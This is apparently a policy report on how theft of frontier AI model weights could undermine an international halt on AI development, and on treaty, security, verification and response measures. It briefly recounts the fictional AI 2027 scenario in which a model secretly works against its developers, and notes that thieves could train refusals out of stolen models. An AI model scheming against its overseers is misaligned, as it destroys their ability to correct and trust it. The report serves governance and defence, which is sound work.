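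Adding more signatories makes mutual restraint harder to sustain if any one of them could start the race. If a signatory has four partners, all equally likely to leave and deciding independently, the chance that at least one leaves is below a third only if each has less than a 10% chance of leaving. But this applies only to signatories with frontier developers or large data centres. A small state with neither could leave without becoming a new competitor to the rest.

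Signatories will also judge the losses differently. A major power for which D equals C would leave after the thief with few chips stole the weights, whatever the others did. Its departure could make leaving the better choice for governments that would otherwise have stayed. The agreement's stability may therefore depend on its most fearful major signatory.

### How the thief's identity changes the decision

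A theft by a non-signatory state comes closest to the two cases in the first table. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind Scher and colleagues' proposed halt, considers a similar danger, that one state rushes to build superintelligence before others can stop it. The team expects the others to try to stop it, but thinks those with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they aren't sure they can. If both the United States and China had signed, most non-signatories that stole the weights would have few enough chips to resemble the first case. If China stayed outside the agreement and stole the weights, it would resemble the second.

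A theft by an outsider doesn't show that any signatory has cheated. The signatories still have good reason to trust each other, and they now have a common opponent.

Resuming development would do little about a gang that stole the weights, because the gang isn't going to overtake anyone in AI development. It may do great harm with the model, but most of that harm would happen whether or not the signatories resumed, so it isn't a reason to resume. The exception is defence, because governments might argue that they need better models to repair their software or detect a biological attack, and ask for an exemption from the limits. If there were a 20% chance that the gang would sell the weights to a state with large data centres, and resuming would cut a signatory's risk by 3 points if it didn't, the average cut would be about 5 points, still below the break-even point of 10.

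A theft by a signatory damages trust much more than it changes the balance of capability. If the weaker of two signatories steals the stronger one's best model, it only catches up, but the victim learns that the other party is willing to steal from it. If the victim used to put the chance of the other leaving the agreement at 10% and now puts it at 40%, which is above the 33% it could tolerate, it should leave too.

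The thief may see the theft as insurance. A trailing signatory has reason to fear that the leader will suddenly resume development from a better position, and having a copy of the leader's model reduces that fear. The theft could make the thief more willing to stay in the agreement and the victim less willing. If the agreement then failed, the two would start the race nearly even, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes the leader take fewer precautions.

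The other signatories may also suspect that the victim of a theft gave the weights away. A government that wanted frontier research to continue could let a friendly state or company outside the agreement copy the weights, then claim they were stolen and share in the results. The MIRI Technical Governance Team doesn't discuss leaked weights, but warns that signatories could secretly collaborate with non-signatories, for instance by moving research to places that nobody monitors.

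A government whose model weights were stolen would find it hard to prove that it hadn't leaked them deliberately, because the copied file would be the same either way and a bribed employee would look much like one following orders. The other signatories would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the government reported the loss promptly, whether its researchers had gone to work for the recipient, and whether it was benefiting from what the recipient did next. Poor security would be ambiguous, since it could be careless or deliberate. A deliberate leak, even to a weak recipient, would damage the agreement more than a theft by a strong gang, because a major signatory would already have decided to cheat.

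### The argument that a theft would end restraint

The most detailed account of the political effects of a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. It draws on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that has tripled the speed at which the American company OpenBrain improves its algorithms. OpenBrain notices an unusual data transfer and tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, China's leading AI company, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its AI computing to a closely guarded, isolated site. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and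 DeepCent hurries to get the stolen model running.

By August, DeepCent has adapted Agent-2 but is working at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China is interested in an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The next month, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the company's newest model is secretly working against them, and the safety team asks to stop using it. The company hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind", so pausing alone could give China the lead.

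The theft makes restraint harder just when OpenBrain has the best reason for it. But the scenario contains no agreement for a theft to undo, so it better illustrates how a theft could prevent restraint than how one could end it. The theft also isn't the only thing making restraint harder, since China has been stealing algorithmic secrets for years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that branch from this point, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down, suggesting that they don't think the theft determines the outcome. They also warn that their forecast becomes much less certain after 2026.

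Some proposals for restraint could give a thief an advantage over the developer. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a foreign laboratory stole a model on the day its training ended and got it running in two weeks. Under the longer wait, the laboratory could use the model to speed up its research for 46 to 76 days before the developer was allowed to.

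Such a head start would matter most if AI had begun to greatly speed up AI research. The leader would then pull further ahead every month, and a signatory that waited to see what the thief did might never catch up. In *AI 2027*, American officials worry that a country six months behind in AI could be defenceless against cyberattacks. If they were right, D would be very large and a signatory would have little time to decide.

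A theft would also strengthen the political argument for building powerful AI. Amodei has written that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. A government that had accepted limits could reply that nobody else had the technology either. Once an authoritarian state had stolen the weights, the government could no longer say that, and its opponents at home would point this out. They could add that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution of everyone inside it, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges.

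### Why restraint could survive

A stolen copy is only as capable as the original, so the thief has to improve it to get ahead. If the thief did so at half the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, it would be 3.5 points ahead of the restrained signatories after six months. If a signatory then resumed at the full pace, it would catch up in another six months.

This gives a signatory a good reason not to leave at once. It can use the first months to find out whether the thief has enough chips and is running the model, and whether the other signatories are staying. Waiting does little harm if the thief turns out to be weak, but much more if AI research is accelerating, or if the signatory has broken up its research teams and would need a year to restart.

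The signatories also keep their chips, and an outsider without many can't easily get more. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few plants run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined the agreement and banned exports, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art chips. Existing chips wear out and go out of date, so the thief would gradually lose its ability to use what it stole. This argument is much weaker if China is outside the agreement, because it already has many chips and is trying to make its own.

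Most importantly, a theft doesn't make frontier development safer. If the parties stopped because they didn't know how to control a more powerful model, they still don't know after someone steals the current one. So r is the same as before, or higher if resuming means racing against the thief. Resuming would help only if a signatory could use a better model to protect itself or to make the thief stop, since resuming alone wouldn't take the stolen model away or prevent the thief from building something dangerous.

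Restraint might also suit the thief. In *AI 2027*, China joins the calls for a pause in October, eight months after the theft, because it has fewer chips and expects to fall further behind. A thief that can't win the race may be willing to sign an agreement if it can keep what it has.

These arguments are strong when the thief has few chips and the signatories learn of the theft soon. They are weaker when the thief has large data centres and its own frontier researchers, especially if it has had the weights for a year. A signatory also has options between staying put and racing, such as trying to disrupt the thief's project, which would reduce q without adding r. So a single theft wouldn't have to end an agreement, but it could if a major signatory believed that the others were about to leave.

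### Fear of theft before one happens

Like a country, a developer that wants to stay ahead can slow down only by as much as its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so. If a rival had stolen the model in March, Anthropic would have lost the lead anyway. A developer that expects to lose its lead to theft may prefer to use the lead before that happens.

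Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one of the company's commitments depend explicitly on having a lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

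Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. A thief that ran a stolen model without safeguards would presumably end this commitment too, so one theft could release Anthropic from both. This is uncertain because the commitment refers to competitors that develop a model, and a thief might only possess one. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

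Anthropic's restraint has long been partly conditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who pushed for the current version recalls that earlier versions allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company gave two main reasons for making this condition more prominent. The first was that it would fall behind less responsible developers if it slowed down alone. The second was that the old policy discouraged it from announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the announcement would have triggered expensive precautions or a pause.

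The lead condition creates a similar temptation, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant and has a commercial reason to conclude that it isn't. If the company's security were weak, it could say that a rival might already have its weights, and nobody could easily disprove it. The blogger thezvi questions whether a cautious developer needs a lead at all, remarking in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example of good practice from second place.

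Weak security also has an effect in the opposite direction. If a rival will soon steal whatever a developer builds, the developer gains less by building it quickly. To compare the two effects, suppose that a developer starts 8 ECI points ahead of its rival, as much as seven months' progress, and must choose between improving at the full 14 points a year and slowing down to 7. The table gives its lead after a year:

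| What the rival does | The developer's lead if it slows down | The developer's lead at full pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steals nothing and improves at full pace | 1 point ahead | 8 points ahead |
| Steals the first model, then improves it at full pace | 7 points behind | Level |
| Steals the first model, then improves it at half pace | Level | 7 points ahead |
| Steals every new model and makes no progress of its own | Level | Level |

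In the first row, the developer can spend a year on caution and still be slightly ahead. A single theft by an equally capable rival removes that margin. In the last row, the developer gains nothing from racing, and if it slows down, the rival has to slow down too.

The loss of the lead should therefore matter more when the rival does its own frontier research and has plenty of chips, as a large Chinese company backed by its government might. The reduced reward for racing should matter more when the rival depends on theft and can steal one model after another. This second case seems less likely, because a developer that discovers a theft will usually improve its security. The Chinese planners in *AI 2027* think they may get only one chance to steal a model, and debate whether to do it immediately or wait for a better one.

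The reduced reward should also influence governments more than companies. A government that wants a military advantage gains little from a model that its opponent also has. But a company loses no customers to a state that steals its model and keeps it secret, so the company still has a commercial reason to race.

Fear of theft can also slow a developer directly, as it did when Anthropic postponed its next training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would be about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A developer might accept such a delay once, but after improving its security it would no longer have that reason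 to wait.

The risk of theft also affects whether governments are willing to sign an agreement. A leading state couldn't regain a lead lost to theft during a halt, so it has reason to insist on better security before it signs. A trailing state could gain by stealing the leader's best model just before the halt began and then signing, since it would stay level with the leader for as long as the agreement lasted. The weeks between the announcement of a halt and its start could therefore be the most tempting time for a theft.

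In one respect, though, weak security can help sustain restraint. Barnett and Scher describe a standoff in which each country holds back because others could sabotage its AI projects. For this to work, they write, security has to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for states to see one another's progress. The same probably applies to a tacit understanding to slow down. Without inspectors, each side relies on spies to learn whether the other is holding back, and some measures that protect the weights would also keep those spies out.

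## How can an agreement be written to limit the damage from a theft?

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted their halt in enough detail to test it against a theft. The November 2025 draft has 15 articles with notes on each. Its main rules are these:

- No party may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or spend more than 10²³ on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
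- Training with more than 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that the parties can monitor.
- A technical body bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.
- By default, parties refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to anyone outside the agreement.

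The draft contains little about weights that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many have public weights, which nobody can recall. People could therefore keep using these models, and the draft limits only how far they may modify them. Companies could also keep running closed models, such as the existing versions of ChatGPT.

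The agreement would also require developers to give the technical body copies of any model they trained under its supervision, if it asked for them. A state that left the agreement would have to show that it could no longer run systems above the limits, but it would do this by giving up its chips and would not have to delete any weights. An appendix on preparatory steps has one line recommending better security for AI projects, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

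The draft does not set a minimum level of security for weights, forbid a party to take another's weights or hand over its own, or require anyone to report a theft. The lack of a rule against handing over weights is surprising, because the notes cite two treaties that ban similar transfers. Nuclear-armed states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention make a similar promise. Scher and colleagues applied this kind of ban only to chips and chipmaking equipment.

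A signatory that stole a rival's model and ran it on declared chips might therefore not break any specific rule, unless it used the model for banned research. The victim could appeal to the general promise not to do anything that materially advances towards superintelligence, but the thief could reply that it was only running an old model.

### Why limits on training miss a thief

Scher and colleagues focus on training because inference is harder to police. In August 2025, they also thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up work on superintelligence much. They write that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement would have to control inference too. Models are closer to meeting that condition now that Claude leads, under human direction, about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

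The 16-chip limit makes sense for training, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they can also run a model with a trillion weights. Scher and colleagues consider reducing the limit to eight, which wouldn't help much. They measure chips by operations per second and treat memory as less important, although a group of chips needs enough memory to hold a large model. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100 but has more memory, and eight H200s can run Kimi K2.5. A limit meant to restrict inference would have to count memory as well.

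Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data, so the draft reasonably defines a group partly by how its chips are connected. But copies of a finished model can run without being connected to each other, so the 14,000 H200s that might run 30,000 agents could in principle be split into 875 groups of 16 in different buildings. The draft forbids parties from splitting up their chips to evade monitoring, but inspectors would have to find many small sites to enforce that.

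Small groups could also modify a stolen model. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week and reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks. Training a very large model takes more memory than running it, so a thief with so few chips would have to use methods that need less memory. These would probably be enough to remove the model's refusals.

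The export controls also have a gap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a non-signatory could still rent chips over the internet from a data centre in a signatory's territory. Monitors there would look for forbidden training, so they would miss a thief that only wanted to run a stolen model. The notes mention a ban on such rentals as an optional addition, and the risk of theft is a good reason to include it.

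### Halting earlier and setting a security standard

The surest protection is to halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist. The parties would give up whatever good the untrained models could have done, and they would have to decide how early to halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals that start to regulate training at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit ten times higher lets developers reach that ability about two years sooner. But an early halt can't protect models that developers have already trained, and those stay valuable under a halt.

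The parties could set a minimum level of security for all models above a certain capability, including those that predate the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues recommend compulsory audits of information security alongside audits of the models. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If the agreement had already halted frontier development, the power to pause it would do little to deter a careless laboratory. The auditors would need authority to order the laboratory to take its weights offline or move them to a safer site.

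The parties couldn't demand SL5 on the first day, because no laboratory can yet meet it. They could require SL4 by a fixed date and SL5 once suitable chips and buildings exist. This would be expensive, and an auditor's report on a laboratory's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. The technical body would also need to meet the standard, since it may hold copies of many companies' models. The draft requires it only to have "robust security practices". Most of these models would be below the limit, but the body could also authorise exceptions above it.

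### Keeping fewer copies

A company that serves customers around the world needs copies of its model in many data centres, but it could keep a withheld model in one or two. If each site had a 0.5% chance of a theft each year, ten sites would have a 22% chance of at least one theft in five years, and two sites would have a 5% chance. Keeping the model at fewer sites makes its use slower or more limited.

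For the most dangerous weights, the parties could go further and encrypt the file with a key that they divide among themselves, so that no government could decrypt it alone. Finke mentions a comparable idea for data centres, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. Scher and colleagues also suggest locating important infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. A developer would probably resist either arrangement for its weights because it would lose control of an expensive asset. A divided key also does not protect against unencrypted copies made earlier.

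Deleting the weights would leave nothing to steal. But the developer would lose the model and couldn't retrain it while the halt lasted, and safety researchers would lose the chance to study it. The bigger problem is that inspectors can't establish that nobody has another copy of a file that fits on a few hard drives, though they can watch somebody destroy a chip and issue a certificate, as the draft requires. If one party deleted its best model and the other secretly kept its own, the cheat would be ahead as soon as the agreement failed. Governments might accept deletion for a model whose main use was to help build biological weapons, since a secret copy would give its holder little advantage, but they are less likely to accept it for a model that gives them a general advantage.

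### Monitoring inference and tracking chips

Inference monitoring could catch a signatory that ran stolen weights in its own declared data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such monitoring difficult because inspectors have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely, which means inference monitoring works only if the weights are already secure.

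An agreement could require operators to register their models and run only those. Inspectors could then check running models against the register, allowing for small changes from further training, and a party found using another's weights would have to explain why. Companies and armed forces would dislike having outsiders inspect what they run, and the register would have no effect on copies in places that nobody monitors.

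Scher and Thiergart also propose building AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. That could restrain ordinary users, but a thief could remove this refusal with further training, as they could any other refusal.

Chip tracking would limit a thief more than any other part of Scher and colleagues' draft. Article V gives the parties 120 days to declare every group of chips above the limit, but an appendix allows two years to find the smallest groups. The table gives this timetable and a rough estimate of how many agents each group could run if it consisted of H200s, at the pace in SemiAnalysis' tests.

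| Size of the group, in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have found it | Agents it could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 2,200 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 220 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 35 |

Tracking chips would do little against a gang with a few machines, but it would make it hard for a signatory to run thousands of agents secretly. It would require sales records, inspections and monitoring at chip factories. It could also miss chips that never appeared in official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

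Outside their own territory, signatories would depend on intelligence and export controls. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for hidden data centres in satellite and infrared images and in the records of companies that supply specialised components. They warn that a data centre that was underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find this way. Export controls would take effect slowly, because a non-signatory could keep using its existing chips for a few years.

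### Banning possession and requiring reports

The easiest provision to write would forbid parties to take, keep, run or pass on another developer's secret weights, and require them to hand over or delete any they found. This would cover a signatory that steals weights instead of training its own model. If the parties worded the ban on passing on weights broadly enough, it would also cover a government that deliberately let a friendly state copy its own weights. The ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason that deletion is hard to prove, but a signatory caught stealing could no longer claim to have complied with the agreement.

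The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a party that discovers a forbidden training run to report it and stop it. A similar duty to report could cover stolen weights. The timetable could follow the draft's procedure for disputes, which gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify. A first report within 36 hours could identify the model and the likely date of the theft, and a fuller one could follow when investigators knew more. The draft also protects whistleblowers who reveal violations, so employees could safely report a theft that their government was hiding.

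The parties could encourage governments to report thefts by treating a loss reported on time as an accident and a hidden loss as a violation. They would still need to investigate, because a government that had leaked its own weights could file a report that met every requirement. Confidential reporting would make other signatories less likely to leave the agreement when a theft occurred, but the technical body would have to keep the reports secret, and under the draft it passes everything it learns to both the United States and China.

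### When inspectors become a way in

A laboratory has reason to keep a rival state's inspectors away from its weights, since any of them might be a spy. A monitoring device could also contain a hidden flaw. Under the precautions that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and the host must approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice). Sensitive facilities can have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

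An agreement must also specify what governments learn and who can order an inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt. Under it, an international agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and a majority of its 15-member council can order a challenge inspection. In the later draft, the United States and China both see all the agency's information, and both must agree to an inspection. This should reassure each power that the agency isn't hiding anything, but if one had stolen the other's weights, it could veto the inspection.

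Strong security would make an agreement harder to verify, because the shielding and isolation that keep spies out of an SL5 site would also hide what its chips were doing. In Scher and colleagues' draft, parties promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" or deliberately hide anything from them. Treaties traditionally use this term for satellites and other remote surveillance, but the draft's definition also includes cyber capabilities. A state caught in a laboratory's network could therefore claim it was checking compliance, and could call an isolated network illegal concealment. An agreement should state plainly that parties may protect their weights and that copying someone else's weights never counts as verification.

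Scher and Thiergart describe several methods that would let inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets:

| Method | What inspectors would learn | How it protects secrets | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings of power use and similar signals | Roughly how the chips are working | Inspectors need no permanent access to code or weights | An operator could probably disguise training |
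| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train a model together | Inspectors need no access to code | New training methods may need less data flow |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Whether the operator described it truthfully | The work runs in a data centre that both sides trust | Such a data centre would be hard to create |
| Secure areas inside chips | Whether a model passes an agreed test | Only code that both sides approve can run | A state might break into current chips |
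| A guarded processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared work | An enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it | It still needs development, perhaps under two years for one version |

Limits on data flow look especially useful against theft. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the model's answers but not the data needed to train jointly with other chips, and it would also slow down a thief trying to copy the weights out. The guarded processor is riskier because it may save copies of a chip's memory, which would include parts of the weights.

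The same principle could apply to the monitoring equipment, which may need to report little more than whether a group of chips is training a large model. If its only outside connection carried one kilobyte a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 32 years. But a few sentences explaining a secret training method could be sent in about a second, so a slow connection protects weights much better than it protects algorithmic insights.

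Most of these methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, but that access endangers the weights. An agreement signed soon would need simpler ways to reduce the conflict between inspection and security. Inspectors could examine a secure building before any weights arrived, as Baker and colleagues suggest when they propose checking data-centre designs for hidden rooms. Laboratories could also store unreleased weights in places with no AI chips, where inspectors would have no training to look for, though nobody could use the models while they were there.

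### Leaving after a theft

An agreement also has to settle when a party may leave. If it has no withdrawal clause, the default rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke sets out. A party can leave if all the others consent. Otherwise, it generally can't withdraw unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

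Article 62 of the convention makes a narrow exception when circumstances change fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must "radically" transform the extent of their remaining obligations. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories have.

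A theft fits Article 62 less well. At first, the thief has only a model as good as the one it copied. The signatories also have the same duty as before to refrain from training, although refraining has become more dangerous. And an agreement with detailed rules on theft would make it hard to argue that nobody had foreseen one. Parties that want a theft to justify withdrawal should therefore write that into the agreement.

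The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets a party leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a major theft might qualify. But the party must surrender or disable its large groups of chips during that year, so it couldn't legally leave in order to race the thief. This removes much of the temptation to leave, but it might also persuade a frightened government to break the agreement instead.

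Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal assumes that signatories keep control of their own chips. It matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He notes that four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Paris climate agreement a year and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

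A state with data centres could be running a stolen model within days, so the notice period after a theft shouldn't be based on construction times. But a notice period of four months may not be too long, because the thief starts level with the signatories and needs time to pull ahead. The table shows how many ECI points the thief would gain while a party waited to leave. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

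| How fast the thief improves the model | 1 month's notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the frontier's recent pace | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7 |
| The frontier's recent pace | 1.2 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Three times that pace | 3.5 | 14 | 42 |

A four-month notice period seems tolerable if the thief improves the model at an ordinary pace, but dangerous if AI has greatly accelerated AI research. Either way, discovering the theft late could do more harm than a long notice period, because the thief gains ground before anyone can give notice. A very short notice period is also dangerous, because each signatory would have to fear that another might leave suddenly, even without a theft.

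Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The possibility of theft weakens that advice, because a state with data centres could steal a frontier model even if it could not develop one.

A temporary change to the limits might make leaving the agreement unnecessary. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A similar clause for thefts could permit specific defensive work, such as training a model to find and repair software flaws. The clause would be much less useful if the suspected thief were the United States or China, because either could prevent the change from lasting beyond 30 days.

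## What should the parties do after weights are stolen?

Nobody can reliably recover stolen weights, because even if the thief returns the file or deletes it in front of inspectors, another copy may exist elsewhere. The parties to an agreement can only limit how much the thief uses the model, prepare defences against that use, and keep one another from resuming development. These aims can conflict. Bombing a data centre, for example, would limit the thief's use of the model but might frighten other states into leaving the agreement.

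### What Wasil and colleagues recommended

The scenario by Wasil and colleagues, in which a foreign state steals a model that its American developer has paused, was part of a 2024 study of how well the US government could handle an AI emergency. The stolen model speeds up AI research about tenfold. The study makes five assumptions:

- Progress could accelerate quickly once AI systems can do AI research.
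- Models could acquire dangerous abilities that their developers didn't want.
- The most powerful models could be agents that pursue goals and make some decisions by themselves.
- Methods of control could improve more slowly than the models do.
- Developers could be unable to determine what goals a model has.

The danger is much smaller if all five are false, but Wasil and colleagues think the government has something to prepare for if even one is true. In their scenario, the foreign state may lose control of the models it builds with the stolen one, or it may keep control and use them to attack other countries.

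Once weights are stolen, the government seems to have few options apart from coordinating with everyone who has a copy, so its preparation beforehand matters. That preparation had gaps. The reporting rules of the time covered only formal safety tests, so a developer that noticed a dangerous ability in some other way didn't have to tell anyone. An official who heard about it might not have known whom to call, or might have told a superior who didn't see why AI that does research was a security problem. The government also had little idea what it would do next.

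Wasil and colleagues recommended an AI emergency office, regular drills and written plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would specify what triggers it, which agency does what, and whom to contact at AI companies and firms that rent out chips. They also wanted the United States to announce that it would treat an attempt to steal weights as a threat to national security.

Some of the gaps have since widened. The reporting rules came from an executive order by President Biden, which also required developers to tell the government who possessed their weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2026 members of Congress had to write to the companies to ask about attempted thefts, which suggests that nobody was routinely collecting this information. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary.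 A tenfold speed-up still looks distant, though. Anthropic estimated that in 2026 its models were far from even doubling the pace of research.

### The first measures

The developer should first close the route the thief used and check whether the thief is still in the network. This protects what the thief has not taken, especially newer models and the algorithmic insights needed to improve the stolen one. Under a halt there may be no newer model to protect, but the insights would still be worth stealing. If the thief copied encrypted files without the key, guarding the key could make the theft worthless. The developer should also send other laboratories the technical details within hours, because they may use the same supplier. Containing the theft could be expensive, since the developer may have to take servers offline and keep researchers away from their code.

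The victim's government then has to decide how much to tell the other parties. Sharing evidence gives them a common view of what happened and makes it harder for one of them to exaggerate the theft as an excuse to leave the agreement. But it may expose spies or codebreaking, and one of the recipients may be the thief. Scher and colleagues point to a common rule among intelligence agencies that nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has used satellite images and documents from its member states to help investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran.

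The signatories should also reassure each other directly, because each may wonder whether the others are about to resume development. They could open their largest data centres to extra inspections and agree not to move chips for a month. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, so voluntary inspections would help.

The developer still has a copy of the stolen model, so it can give defenders access to it. Software companies could use the model to look for the flaws that the thief is likely to find, without anyone exceeding the limits on training. The main drawbacks are the chips this requires and the risk that a defender misuses a model with fewer safeguards. A more basic objection is that defence may be too slow. Scher and colleagues argue that attackers could get ahead before all the important systems are repaired, and that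 some biological weapons may be impractical to defend against at any speed. This measure is therefore most useful against hacking, and it has to begin in the first week after the theft.

### Chips, sanctions and an offer to join

The draft already bars sales of AI chips to non-signatories by default, so a chip embargo would add nothing against a thief that hasn't signed. But the parties could have cloud companies close the thief's accounts. This would take only days, though it would hurt innocent customers and do little to a state with its own data centres. The parties could also extend the embargo to networking and cooling equipment. The annotated treaty from If Anyone Builds It counts these as AI hardware, but its rules on sales cover only chips and the machines that make them.

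Sanctions are slower still. In both drafts, parties should normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force. Scher and colleagues mention two cases with opposite results. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the UN lifted most of its sanctions in return. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite sanctions. Sanctions therefore seem more useful as something to lift in exchange for concessions than as a way to make a determined state give up what it has. They also hurt the countries that impose them, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto UN sanctions against itself or an ally.

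The parties could instead offer the thief membership in the agreement. The thief would declare its chips, accept the limits on training and keep the stolen model at a site that inspectors had checked. In return, the parties could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues suggest as ways to attract new members.

The thief might keep a hidden copy, but could do little with it without hidden chips. A more serious problem is that a state that would have joined for nothing might steal a model first to get better terms. To avoid rewarding theft, the parties could promise every new member the same access to frontier models through a signatory's service. A thief that was already doing well with the model might refuse, but the parties would lose little by making the offer, and it is the only measure here that could bring the thief's chips under inspection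 without conflict.

### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the annotated treaty allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort. A party may act if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking its rules in order to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. It may use a cyberattack to sabotage the project, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and not be used to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and a council reviews the action afterwards. The draft by Scher and colleagues has almost the same article, but its council initially consists of the United States and China, so each would help review its own attacks.

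A state that only ran a stolen model probably wouldn't meet the condition for an attack. Training it further could change that, because under the annotated treaty anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 20,000 H100s would pass the limit on further training in about 84 minutes. The thief could give the parties legal grounds to attack almost at once, although the parties might not find out for months.

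The promise not to retaliate also binds only the parties, so a non-signatory could still treat an attack on its data centre as an act of war. The article relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and states disagree about how far it lets them strike first.

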